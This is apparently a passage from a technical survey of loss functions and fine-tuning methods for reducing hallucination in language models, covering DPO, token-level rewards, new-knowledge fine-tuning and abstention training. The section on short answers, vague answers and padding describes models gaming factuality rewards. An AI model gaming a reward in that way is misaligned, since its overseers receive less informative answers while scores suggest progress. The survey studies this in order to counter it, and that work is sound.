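In the question about the Midland Trail, the right answer is U.S. Highway 60 and the wrong one is U.S. Highway 70. Suppose a model starts its answer with "U.S. Highway" with probability 0.3, then continues with "60" with probability 0.4 or "70" with probability 0.3. The right answer then has a probability of 0.12 and the wrong one 0.09. Training on the right answer might raise the probability of the shared opening to 0.8 and of "60" to 0.5, and lower that of "70" to 0.25. The right answer now has a probability of 0.40, and the loss has fallen from 2.12 to 0.92. But the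 probability of the wrong answer has also more than doubled, to 0.20.

Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, measured a similar problem in a small dialogue model. After ordinary training, the model assigned higher probability to statements that contradicted an earlier one (average perplexity 12.5) than to neutral statements (36.7). Given one of each, it chose the neutral statement only 18% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that this is partly because a contradiction reuses many of the words it contradicts. Plausible false answers also often share words with the true answer.

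### Lowering the probability of unwanted words

Unlikelihood training adds a penalty for words that the model should not produce. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, introduced it to stop models from repeating themselves. At each position, the loss is

$$L = -\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \in C} \log\left(1 - p(c \mid y_{<t})\right)$$

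The first term is cross-entropy on the target word $y_t$. The second grows as the unwanted words in the set $C$ become more probable, and α sets its strength. The best α differs between tasks and datasets, according to *Multi-level Adaptive Contrastive Learning for Knowledge Internalization in Dialogue Generation* (2023).

In the toy example about Australia's capital, cross-entropy alone changes the logits of Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne by +0.60, −0.50 and −0.10 times the step size. With Sydney as the unwanted word and α = 1, these multiples become +1, −1 and 0. The downward push on Sydney is twice its probability, so the push falls to 0.02 once the probability reaches 0.01. If Sydney's probability were above 0.5, the loss would raise the logit of every word outside $C$, including Melbourne.

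Li and colleagues applied the penalty to contradictions, which raised the contradictions' perplexity from 12.5 to 248.9, and the model favored the neutral statement 78% of the time. Perplexity on ordinary dialogue rose only from 11.4 to 11.9. The gap in perplexity between contradictions and true statements was much smaller when the two differed by one detail, as is the case for many factual errors. For a speaker who had worked in real estate for 12 years, a version with "fifteen years" had a perplexity of only 17.6, compared with 3.8 for a consistent statement.

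### Comparing whole answers

A contrastive loss makes a right answer $a^+$ compete with one or more wrong answers $a^-_j$. Each answer gets a score $s$, such as its log-probability, and a common form of the loss is

$$L_{con} = -\log \frac{e^{s(a^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(a^+)/\tau} + \sum_j e^{s(a^-_j)/\tau}}$$

A lower temperature τ makes the loss depend more on the highest-scoring wrong answers. With log-probabilities as scores and τ = 1, the fraction is the right answer's share of the total probability, as in MC2. In the highway example, this share rises from 0.57 to 0.67 and the contrastive loss falls from 0.56 to 0.41. But only the ratio of the probabilities matters, so 0.04 and 0.02 would give the same loss as 0.40 and 0.20.

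Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also compares two answers, but it measures how far each has moved since training began. For a question $x$, a better answer $y_w$ and a worse answer $y_l$, the loss is

$$L_{DPO} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\right) \qquad \text{where } \Delta_i = \log p_{\text{new}}(y_i \mid x) - \log p_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)$$

Here $p_{\text{new}}$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, $p_{\text{old}}$ is the probability from a fixed copy made before training, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Each $\Delta$ is therefore the change in an answer's log-probability since training began. The constant β controls how strongly the loss responds to these changes.

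At the start both changes are zero, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. With β = 0.1, suppose the right answer's log-probability rises by 1 and the wrong one's falls by 2. The difference is 3, and the loss falls to −log σ(0.3), or 0.554. If the right answer's log-probability instead falls by 1 and the wrong one's falls by 4, the difference is still 3 and the loss is the same. The table shows the resulting probabilities when the right answer starts at 0.20 and the wrong one at 0.30. Its last column adds the right answer's cross-entropy to the DPO loss.

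| State of the model | Right answer | Wrong answer | All other answers | DPO loss | DPO loss plus cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 2.30 |
| Changes of +1 and −2 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.554 | 1.16 |
| Changes of −1 and −4 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.554 | 3.16 |

In the last row, the model has learned to avoid the wrong answer, but the right answer now has barely a third of its original probability. Most of the probability has moved to answers outside the pair, which may also be false.

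### Why the right answer can lose, and what helps

*MaPPO* (2025) cites two analyses, one by Pal et al. and one by Tajwar et al., which found that DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred answer. One cause is the squeezing effect, in which lowering the probability of an already improbable answer shifts probability mainly to outputs that were already likely.

Suppose training in the toy example only lowers Melbourne's probability. One full-size step changes the probabilities of Sydney, Canberra and Melbourne from 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 to 0.56, 0.41 and 0.03. A second step changes them to 0.61, 0.38 and 0.01. Melbourne had little probability left to lose, so the second step also moved some from Canberra, the right answer, to Sydney. In DPO, the upward push on the right answer would prevent this if both answers were single words. In longer answers, the model predicts many of the words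 after different preceding text, so the upward and downward pushes cancel less exactly.

The risk is greatest when the two answers are similar. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) found that DPO can then move probability from the preferred answer to one with the opposite meaning. In one case, training a model to refuse unsafe requests made it less likely to refuse. This is a concern for factual training, where the most natural pairs differ only in a name or a date.

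Several changes to the method or the data can help:

- Adding cross-entropy on the right answer penalizes its decline. In the table above, the bad outcome then has a higher loss than the starting point. The added term needs enough weight, though: at 0.1 instead of 1, the bad outcome would still score better than the start (0.82 against 0.85).
- *Unintentional Unalignment* removes pairs whose answers have very similar internal representations, which prevented the failure in its refusal experiment.
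- *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the downward push only for wrong answers that are already very improbable, and *MaPPO* uses prior knowledge to soften it.

*Rethinking DPO* (2025) compared some remedies in a toy model. Under plain DPO, the probabilities of both the right and wrong answers fell toward zero. A variant called DPOP, which penalizes a drop in the right answer's probability, kept that probability from falling but didn't raise it. Adding cross-entropy raised it, as did the paper's own variant, BDPO. Whatever the remedy, a developer should track the right answer's log-probability during training, because the gap between the answers can grow while both become less likely.

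### Factual preference pairs without human labels

DPO trains on pairs of answers, and labelling pairs for factual accuracy by hand is expensive. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) cite a cost of about $2,000 for checking 505 short biographies in *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality*. They built their pairs automatically instead, and their work was an early demonstration that preference training could reduce factual errors in longer answers.

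They asked Llama 1 7B for ten biographies of each of 288 people, and for six answers to each of six questions about 150 medical conditions. GPT-3.5 split every answer into single claims. They then scored the answers in two ways:

- **Checking against Wikipedia.** A small model trained for fact-checking judged whether the relevant article supported each claim. The answer's score, called FactScore, was the fraction of supported claims.
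- **Using the model's own confidence.** GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as "When was Yo-Yo Ma born?", and Llama 1 answered it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of the most common answer. No reference text was needed.

In each pair of answers to the same prompt, the higher-scoring one became the preferred answer. Ten biographies per person give 45 pairs, so 288 people yield up to 12,960 pairs. Before DPO, Tian and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning on all the sampled answers, good and bad, which should also make the worse answers more likely when DPO begins.

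The table shows their results for Llama 2 7B on new people and conditions. It includes Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained on human preferences, and two methods that Tian and colleagues applied to the supervised model. DoLa is a decoding method that contrasts predictions from different layers, and inference-time intervention edits activations. Fact counts are averages per answer, and the error rate is the share of claims that were incorrect or irrelevant.

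| Method | Biographies: right / wrong facts | Biographies: error rate | Medical: right / wrong facts | Medical: error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.5 / 6.5 | 31.3% | 10.7 / 6.2 | 37.3% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 21.4 / 6.3 | 22.6% | 9.6 / 6.7 | 38.1% |
| DoLa | 13.3 / 6.5 | 31.6% | 9.9 / 6.1 | 37.3% |
| Inference-time intervention | 13.3 / 5.6 | 28.8% | 9.4 / 4.3 | 31.0% |
| DPO, Wikipedia scores | 19.3 / 2.8 | 12.0% | 13.3 / 3.0 | 19.1% |
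| DPO, confidence scores | 11.7 / 3.5 | 21.7% | 12.9 / 5.3 | 29.4% |

DPO with Wikipedia scores cut the number of wrong facts by more than half compared with supervised fine-tuning, and the answers also contained more right facts. For biographies, the abstract reports a 53% reduction in error rate relative to Llama 2 Chat, but the table shows a drop from 22.6% to 12.0%, which is a 47% reduction. For medical questions, the 50% reduction reported in the abstract matches the table.

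On Llama 1, DPO with Wikipedia scores again had lower error rates than DoLa and inference-time intervention. On biographies, its error rate was 18.8%, against 26.3% for DoLa and 27.0% for inference-time intervention. On medical questions, it was 25.4%, against 36.0% for DoLa and 46.2% for inference-time intervention, which did worse than supervised fine-tuning (40.0%). Adding DoLa to the DPO model lowered the error rate by about 2 to 4 points in three of four cases and raised it by 0.7 points in the other.

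This comparison somewhat favors DPO, because its training used the same kind of prompt and the same score as the test. The probes for inference-time intervention also used FactScore labels, but DoLa needs no labels. Human checkers confirmed the gain. On 25 answers per model, they rated 58.2% of facts in Llama 1's biographies as correct before DPO and 84.6% after.

The advantage over DoLa almost disappeared outside the training domain. When Tian and colleagues trained Llama 2 Chat on medical pairs and tested it on biographies, the error rate was 20.4%, compared with 20.7% for DoLa without training. When they trained on biographies and tested on medical questions, the rates were 36.5% and 37.6%. The Wikipedia-based training also reduced fluency. GPT-4 rated the resulting text more fluent than the supervised model's in only 33% of cases, compared with 16% for DoLa and 75% for confidence-based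 DPO.

### Teaching a model to recognize wrong words

DPO gives a whole answer one label even if only a date in it is wrong. Huang, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift*, label each word instead. Their method, TOPL, uses summaries into which a language model has inserted errors, such as "October" for "November". For each token $k$, a small added classifier predicts the probability $p_k$ that the token is faithful to the document. The label $z_k$ is 1 for a faithful token and 0 for an inserted error:

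$$L = -\sum_k \left[ z_k \log p_k + (1 - z_k) \log (1 - p_k) \right]$$

Training adjusts the classifier and the LoRA matrices in the model. Huang and colleagues then discard the classifier, keep the LoRA changes and let the model write as usual. Its summaries improve even though it was trained only to recognize errors. They explain this by suggesting that the LoRA matrices learn both to detect signs of an error in the activations and to push the activations away from it, much as activation editing does.

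They tested the method on 11 summarization datasets that differed from the training data, where another model scored how well each document supported its summary. The averages below run from 0 to 1:

| Training | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.851 | 0.856 | 0.822 |
| DPO | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.812 |
| Unlikelihood | 0.837 | 0.866 | 0.830 |
| TOPL | 0.873 | 0.862 | 0.840 |

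The gains over supervised fine-tuning were about 1 to 2 points. Training on faithful tokens alone worked noticeably worse than training on a similarly sized mix of faithful and unfaithful tokens. Random labels did much worse than correct ones on Llama and Gemma, but Qwen improved over its untrained version even with random labels, so correct labels cannot explain all of its gain. The method also worked for translation, but Huang and colleagues did not test it on question answering.

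### Factual rewards and credit for single words

DPO and TOPL learn from a fixed set of answers. Reinforcement learning scores new answers as the model writes them, so the wrong answers it learns from are its current mistakes. A checker extracts the claims from each answer and compares them with a reference text. The reward $r_i$ can be 1 for an answer with no false claim and 0 otherwise, or it can be the share of claims that are right. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, turns the rewards into advantages:

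$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes every token in an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of eight answers have no errors, those two each get an advantage of 1.73 and the other six each get −0.58. Every token in those six answers then becomes less likely, even though most of them are fine. In *BALTO*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that wrong tokens made up only 2.8% of Qwen3 8B's average answer to financial questions.

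Their method, BALTO, gives credit to single tokens instead. The checker marks the smallest wrong part of each false claim. In "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024", that might be only "11.4%". If an answer has $N^-$ wrong tokens and $N^+$ tokens in supported claims, the advantages are

$$A_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{for a wrong token} \\ N^-/N^+ & \text{for a token in a supported claim} \\ 0 & \text{for any other token} \end{cases}$$

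If an answer has 3 wrong tokens and 60 supported ones, each wrong token gets −1 and each supported one gets 0.05, so the total is zero. An answer with no errors gets no advantage.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on several tasks that require answers based on supplied documents. The table covers RAGTruth, which mixes several such tasks, and FinLLM-Eval, which contains the financial questions. "Error-free" is the percentage of answers with no false claims. "Full" is the percentage of answers with at least as many claims as the untrained model's answer to the same question.

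| Training | RAGTruth: error-free | RAGTruth: full | FinLLM-Eval: error-free | FinLLM-Eval: full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4 | reference | 34.6 | reference |
| DPO | 52.4 | 11.6 | 41.4 | 60.2 |
| GRPO, all-or-nothing reward | 89.8 | 55.6 | 90.2 | 39.1 |
| GRPO, share of right claims | 92.0 | 73.8 | 91.7 | 51.1 |
| BALTO | 98.4 | 71.1 | 92.5 | 57.9 |
| BALTO, no credit for supported tokens | 86.0 | 64.0 | 78.2 | 36.1 |
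| BALTO, fixed credit of 1 | 72.2 | 89.8 | 49.6 | 77.4 |

The full version of BALTO and GRPO with either reward produced far more error-free answers than DPO. Each DPO pair consisted of an answer and a minimally corrected copy, so the similarity problem may have contributed to DPO's weaker results, although Li and colleagues did not test this. When GRPO's reward is the share of right claims, BALTO leads it by 6.4 points on RAGTruth but by only 0.8 on the financial questions.

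The same Qwen model checked answers in training and judged them in the test, which could inflate these scores. Two other measures are more independent. On ConFiQA, where passages contradict well-known facts and the right answer follows the passage, a rule-based accuracy score rose from 70.6 to 80.2. A separate judge, DeepSeek-v3.2, also usually preferred BALTO's answers to those of the other reinforcement learning methods. The exception was the smaller Qwen3 4B on financial questions, where GRPO with the share of right claims as its reward won 57.7% of comparisons.

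BALTO depends heavily on its checker. Human annotators agreed with about 81% of its judgments that a claim was false, so roughly one in five flagged claims was not false. Such mistakes lead to more errors in the answers. When Li and colleagues deliberately marked 20% of the supported tokens as wrong, the share of error-free answers to financial questions fell from 92.5% to 76.5%. Missing 20% of the wrong tokens lowered it only to 87.5%.

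### Short answers, vague answers and padding

A model can increase its factuality reward without becoming more accurate. Suppose each claim it makes has a 97% chance of being right, independently of the others. An answer with 20 claims is free of errors 54% of the time, and one with 5 claims 86% of the time, so an all-or-nothing reward favors short answers. Rewarding the share of right claims removes this effect when all claims are equally reliable, but when they aren't, the model can still raise its score by keeping only the safest ones. It can also raise its score by abstaining or by making vague statements, such as "revenue changed in 2024", that are hard for a checker to refute.

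Rewarding every correct claim creates the opposite problem, since the model can pad its answers with easy facts. The last two rows of the table show both effects. Without credit for supported tokens, only 36.1% of financial answers were full. With a fixed credit of 1, 77.4% were full, but only 49.6% were free of errors.

BALTO limits both incentives by matching the credit to the penalty within each answer. Adding safe claims doesn't increase the total credit, and an error-free answer gets no extra credit for being short or long. Vague wording gets no direct credit, but it may still become more likely as training makes specific wrong words less likely. The safeguard is therefore only partial, and 42% of BALTO's financial answers had fewer claims than the untrained model's.

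That figure probably overstates the loss, because a second set of answers from the untrained model would also sometimes fall short of the first by chance. The same problem affects Q-Score, Li and colleagues' combined measure, which multiplies the share of error-free answers by the share of full answers and counts all of the untrained model's answers as full by definition. The untrained Qwen3 4B has a higher Q-Score than its BALTO version on RAGTruth (62.2 to 53.3) and on the financial questions (57.1 to 37.3), even though BALTO raised the error-free share from 62.2% to 94.0% on RAGTruth and from 57.1% to 88.7% on the financial questions.

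Comparing answers with a reference answer avoids this problem. On MT-RAG, a set of conversations based on documents, BALTO raised the share of the reference answer's words that the model reproduced from 44.7% to 47.4%, while GRPO with the share of right claims as its reward left it almost unchanged at 44.4%. Tian and colleagues guarded against short answers by reporting right and wrong facts separately. Confidence-based DPO reduced the wrong facts in Llama 2's biographies from 6.5 to 3.5 per biography, but it also reduced the right facts from 13.5 to 11.7, so the biographies became more accurate partly by becoming less informative.

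## Matching the training to what the model already knows

Most of the losses described so far do not depend on whether the model already knows the target answer. Faithful Finetuning, for instance, trains a model to write out a Wikipedia fact even if the model never learned it. Researchers have long suspected that training a model to state facts it does not know increases hallucination, because the model may learn to state things without knowing them.

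### What unfamiliar facts do to familiar ones

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this suspicion on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They used short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?" and first measured what the model knew. For each question they wrote ten prompts, each with four randomly chosen sample questions, and took one greedy answer and 16 random samples per prompt, or 170 answers in all. They then sorted the questions into four groups:

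- Highly known (24% of questions): the greedy answer was always right.
- Maybe known (23%): the greedy answer was sometimes right.
- Weakly known (17%): the greedy answer was never right, but a random sample sometimes was.
- Unknown (36%): no answer was right.

The experiment used training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. Fine-tuning ran either until the model's accuracy on separate questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, or for 50 passes, by which time the model had learned every training example. No test question appeared in the training data, so the model had to answer from what it already knew.

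The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. At the early stopping point it had learned few of them, and removing them from the training set made almost no difference. The harm came with longer training. A linear formula fits the test accuracy (in percent) well:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,K - 8.3\,U$$

Here $K$ and $U$ are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far. Learning unknown facts that make up a tenth of the set therefore lowers the score by about 0.8 points. On seven kinds of question that were absent from training, the pattern was the same but weaker, with coefficients of 3.2 for $K$ and −3.0 for $U$.

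Gekhman and colleagues also trained the model on one group at a time. The table gives the percentage of right answers:

| Training facts | All questions, early stop | All questions, 50 passes | Highly known questions, early stop | Highly known questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
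| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

After 50 training passes over facts it did not know, the model failed on almost half of the questions it had always answered correctly before. The best training set consisted of facts the model recalled only some of the time, which suggests that training helps most where recall is unreliable.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to the unknown questions, which made up half of the training set, with "I don't know". With the original answers, the model answered every test question and got 43.0% right at the early stopping point. With the replacements, it answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all test questions, wrong answers fell from 57.0% to 22.4%, while right answers fell from 43.0% to 36.3%. Training past the early stopping point no longer lowered accuracy on the questions the model answered.

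### Lost facts and lost abstention

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, which are newer than PaLM 2 but still small (1.5 to 8 billion parameters). They trained the models on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested them on other highly known facts. In the smallest model, accuracy on the test facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy did not fall when they left out the unknown facts. The larger models followed the same pattern.

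Kaplan and colleagues, however, disagree with the earlier work about the cause. Gekhman and colleagues had proposed that the model learned to guess, partly because the effect spread to unrelated kinds of question. Kaplan and colleagues tested that explanation by teaching a model which countries invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both kinds of place were equally unknown, so if unknown facts taught the model to guess, both should have lowered accuracy by similar amounts. But a million facts about realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the codes never lowered it by more than 4. With 10,000 facts, the drop was 10.3 points for realistic names, 7.2 for names with one code-like piece, 3.8 for names with two, and 2.1 for pure codes.

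On this account, new facts interfere with old facts about similar things. The model represents Bergadena and Milan similarly, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan toward Greece.

The experiment is convincing about forgetting, but it only counts answers to questions that the model could once answer. Evidence suggests that fine-tuning also makes models less likely to decline questions they never could answer, where guessing matters most. In *SEAT* (2025), ordinary fine-tuning on new facts cut the rate at which models declined questions they had no basis for answering to less than 5% on two test sets and less than 20% on a third.

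One of the two remedies for forgetting that Kaplan and colleagues offer is to train only the attention layers and freeze the rest, which suits a model that only needs to learn a task. With this method, their smallest model learned 1% of the unknown facts and kept 93.1% accuracy on the test facts, compared with 78.0% when they trained every layer. Faithful Finetuning also adjusts only attention matrices, so it may teach the model few new facts despite its fact loss, although Kaplan and colleagues did not test it.

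If the model does need new facts, they recommend self-distillation, which adds a penalty for drifting away from an earlier copy of the model:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, D_{KL}(\text{earlier copy} \,\|\, \text{current model})$$

The earlier copy has been trained for one pass, on known facts only. This method kept accuracy on the test facts at 91% and taught the unknown facts almost as well as ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA and the other methods that restrict changes to the weights ended between 78% and 84% on the same test facts, although many developers choose LoRA partly because it should limit forgetting.

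### Why guessing pays

A model may also guess because its developers reward it for guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who is 30% sure of an answer expects 0.3 points from guessing and 0 from leaving a blank, so guessing is always at least as good. Developers choose among models by their scores on tests graded this way. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

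They propose to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question itself and to deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. Someone with confidence $c$ in an answer then expects a score of

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $c$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points (the paper gives 2, but its own formula yields 3). An answer with 30% confidence is then worth 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points, so abstaining is better. An answer with 90% confidence is worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points.

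Some errors arise in the first stage of training, on large amounts of text, and better grading would not remove them. Kalai and colleagues argue that some facts follow no pattern, so a model can only memorize them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect the resulting model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. They argue that later training could teach the model to admit when it doesn't know, but that current benchmarks discourage such admissions.

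Later researchers have mostly accepted the diagnosis and applied it to training as well as benchmarks. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* uses a reward that trains a model to estimate its probability of being right and to abstain when that probability is below a threshold set by the user.

However, a penalty for errors helps only if the model's confidence tracks its accuracy. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, sampled ten answers per question from Llama 3 8B and found that it gave the identical answer all ten times for about 12% of its hallucinations on one test. A model that is fully confident in a wrong answer will give it at any confidence threshold. Such a penalty also does not address forgetting, since a model that has come to place Milan in Greece may do so with full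 confidence.

In reinforcement learning, too large a penalty for errors can also teach a model to abstain on questions it sometimes gets right. Suppose a model is right 10% of the time on a type of question, and a correct answer earns one point while an error loses one point. Guessing then scores −0.8 on average and abstaining scores 0, so training favors abstention. Once all eight responses in a GRPO group are abstentions, they have the same reward, so every advantage is zero and training has no signal that could bring the right answers back. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) is about this kind of collapse.

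Kalai and colleagues concede that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories. These categories leave out how serious an error is and hedged answers, such as "in autumn" when the question asks for a date.

### Training a model to mark what it does not know

A developer who wants a model to abstain has to decide which training questions it should abstain on. R-Tuning, an early method from Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, decides this with a single attempt:

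1. The untrained model answers each training question once.
2. If the answer matches the reference, the developer adds "I am sure" to the end of the reference answer. If it doesn't, the developer adds "I am unsure".
3. The developer fine-tunes the model with cross-entropy loss on the answer and the added phrase.

R-Tuning therefore trains the model to give both the right answer and a statement about whether it knew that answer. To test the result, Zhang and colleagues ranked answers by confidence and measured how well the ranking placed correct answers above wrong ones. R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons. The gain was largest for LLaMA 13B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, where the ranking score rose from 51.9 to 68.9. However, R-Tuning still trains the model on the reference answers to questions it got wrong, so it doesn't avoid the problem that Gekhman and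 colleagues found. It was also among the methods that weakened models' existing tendency to abstain in *SEAT*.

A single attempt is a noisy test of whether a model knows an answer. If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, R-Tuning has a 40% chance of labeling that question "unsure". *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) attributes high rates of abstention or hallucination to such noise near the boundary of a model's knowledge.

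Knowledge-weighted fine-tuning, from *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026), replaces the single attempt with a graded score. It works as follows:

1. The untrained model answers each training question five times, each time with three different sample questions in the prompt and some randomness in the choice of words.
2. A second model, Gemma 3 12B, judges each answer. In a check of 500 answers, it agreed with a human annotator about 93% of the time, while exact matching of words agreed in only 63% to 71% of cases.
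3. The knowledge score $s$ is the share of the five answers that are right.
4. If the score is 0, the developer adds a special "I don't know" token after the reference answer.
5. The developer fine-tunes the model with cross-entropy loss, multiplying the loss on each example by a weight:

$$w = \frac{5s + 1}{6}$$

A question the model never answered correctly has a weight of 1/6, or about 0.17. Two right answers out of five give a score of 0.4 and a weight of 0.5, and five out of five give a weight of 1. Each weight applies to the whole example, unlike the word weights in Faithful Finetuning.

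Knowledge weights shift training considerably toward questions the model already answers correctly. Llama 3.2 3B never gave a correct answer to 47.7% of the HaluEval questions and always answered 12.5% correctly. With equal weights, these two groups have the same shares of the total weight as they have of the questions. Knowledge weights reduce the never-correct group's share to 18.6% and raise the always-correct group's share to 29.2%.

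Putting the token after the answer worked better than starting with the token or replacing the whole answer with it. The model writes its best guess first and then judges it, so an application can hide the guess or show it with a warning.

### Needless abstention and unmarked errors

The main tests used Llama 3.2 3B, trained on 8,000 of the 10,000 HaluEval questions and tested on the rest. The model answered 29.8% of the test questions correctly after knowledge-weighted fine-tuning, compared with 31.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 30.3% after R-Tuning. These figures include correct answers that the model marked "I don't know", which made up 50.2% of correct answers after R-Tuning and 11.4% after knowledge-weighted fine-tuning. On two sets of questions unlike the training data, these shares were more than 70% and less than 20%, respectively.

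Most of the improvement on HaluEval seems to come from the better labels. With the new labels and equal weights, needless abstention fell from 50.2% to 22.3%, and the knowledge weights lowered it further to 11.4%. The new labeling is less likely to mark a question as unknown when the model can often answer it. If the model gets a question right 60% of the time, it will fail all five attempts only 1% of the time.

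The published rates also make it possible to work out all four outcomes per 100 HaluEval questions:

| Training | Right, unmarked | Right, marked "I don't know" | Wrong, marked "I don't know" | Wrong, unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 31.0 | 0 | 0 | 69.0 |
| R-Tuning | 15.1 | 15.2 | 62.4 | 7.3 |
| Knowledge-weighted | 26.4 | 3.4 | 39.6 | 30.6 |

The last column, however, shows that knowledge-weighted fine-tuning leaves four times as many wrong answers unmarked as R-Tuning does. Unmarked answers are right 46% of the time with knowledge weighting and 67% with R-Tuning.

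Which method is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. Under the scoring Kalai and colleagues propose, an unmarked right answer earns 1 point, an answer marked "I don't know" earns 0, and an unmarked wrong answer incurs a penalty. Knowledge-weighted fine-tuning scores higher if the penalty is less than about half a point, and R-Tuning scores higher if it is more. With a 1-point penalty, knowledge-weighted fine-tuning totals −4.2 and R-Tuning 7.8. On SciQ, an easier set of science questions, the methods tie at a penalty of about 1.2 points. A developer could probably make either method mark more or fewer answers by changing how probable the "I don't know" mark must be before it counts, so results at a single setting don't show which method better separates right answers from wrong ones.

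The evidence is also limited to models with 3 billion parameters. A second one, Qwen 2.5 3B, averaged 40.0% accuracy over three datasets with knowledge weighting and 39.8% with ordinary fine-tuning. Calderon and colleagues found that large models lack far fewer facts than small ones, so five wrong answers from a large model may reflect poor recall rather than missing knowledge. A model that can produce a fact in 10% of attempts still has a 59% chance of failing all five. Training would then teach the model to say it doesn't know a fact that reinforcement learning might have taught it to recall.

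Using only the weights, without the "I don't know" token, gave the best average accuracy on both models, 39.2% for Llama and 41.2% for Qwen, compared with 38.0% and 39.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. The weights alone may therefore be worthwhile for a developer who doesn't need the model to abstain.

Any measure of abstention also depends on whether test questions are sorted by what the model knew before or after fine-tuning. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) sorts them by whether the model answered correctly before fine-tuning, then checks whether the fine-tuned model still answers the questions it got right and abstains on those it got wrong. This reveals when a model has forgotten facts and now abstains on questions about them. Sorting by what the model knows after fine-tuning would count those abstentions as justified.

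A mark at the end is too coarse for longer answers, because a model may know only half of a biography. In *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2026) build training data from what a model can and cannot reliably generate, so that the model learns to give the part it is confident about and abstain from the rest.

### Putting doubt into single words

SEAL, from Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models*, needs no separate test of what the model knows. It adds a reject token to the vocabulary and changes the target of the cross-entropy loss wherever the model's top prediction is wrong. Part of the target probability, α, moves from the right word to the reject token:

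$$\alpha = 0.5 \left(1 - \frac{p(\text{right word})}{p(\text{top word})}\right)$$

In the toy example about Australia's capital, Canberra has a probability of 0.40 and Sydney 0.50, so α is 0.5 × (1 − 0.40/0.50), or 0.1. The new target is 0.9 for Canberra and 0.1 for the reject token. If Canberra had only 0.05 and Sydney 0.85, α would be 0.47, and nearly half of the target would go to the reject token. The loss thus lets the model express doubt about a fact it doesn't know, rather than full confidence. A second term penalizes any probability on the reject token when the model's top prediction is already right.

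In the main experiments, SEAL doesn't make the model abstain. The model never writes the reject token. Instead, the decoder keeps eight candidate answers as it goes and lowers the score of those in which the reject token was probable. Percentages of right answers for Llama 3 8B, and the share of supported claims in its biographies, were as follows:

| Training | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | Biographies |
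|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0 | 37.3 | 33.2 | 33.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 64.1 | 35.7 | 32.3 | 25.0 |
| SEAL | 66.5 | 39.5 | 39.0 | 29.8 |

SEAL recovered some or all of the accuracy lost in fine-tuning, and on two of the question sets it did better than the model before fine-tuning. A larger model, Mistral Nemo 12B, stayed below its original accuracy on all four sets of short questions that Huang and colleagues used. Their comparison also somewhat favors SEAL, which searched over eight candidates while the other methods used greedy decoding, so the search may account for part of the gain.

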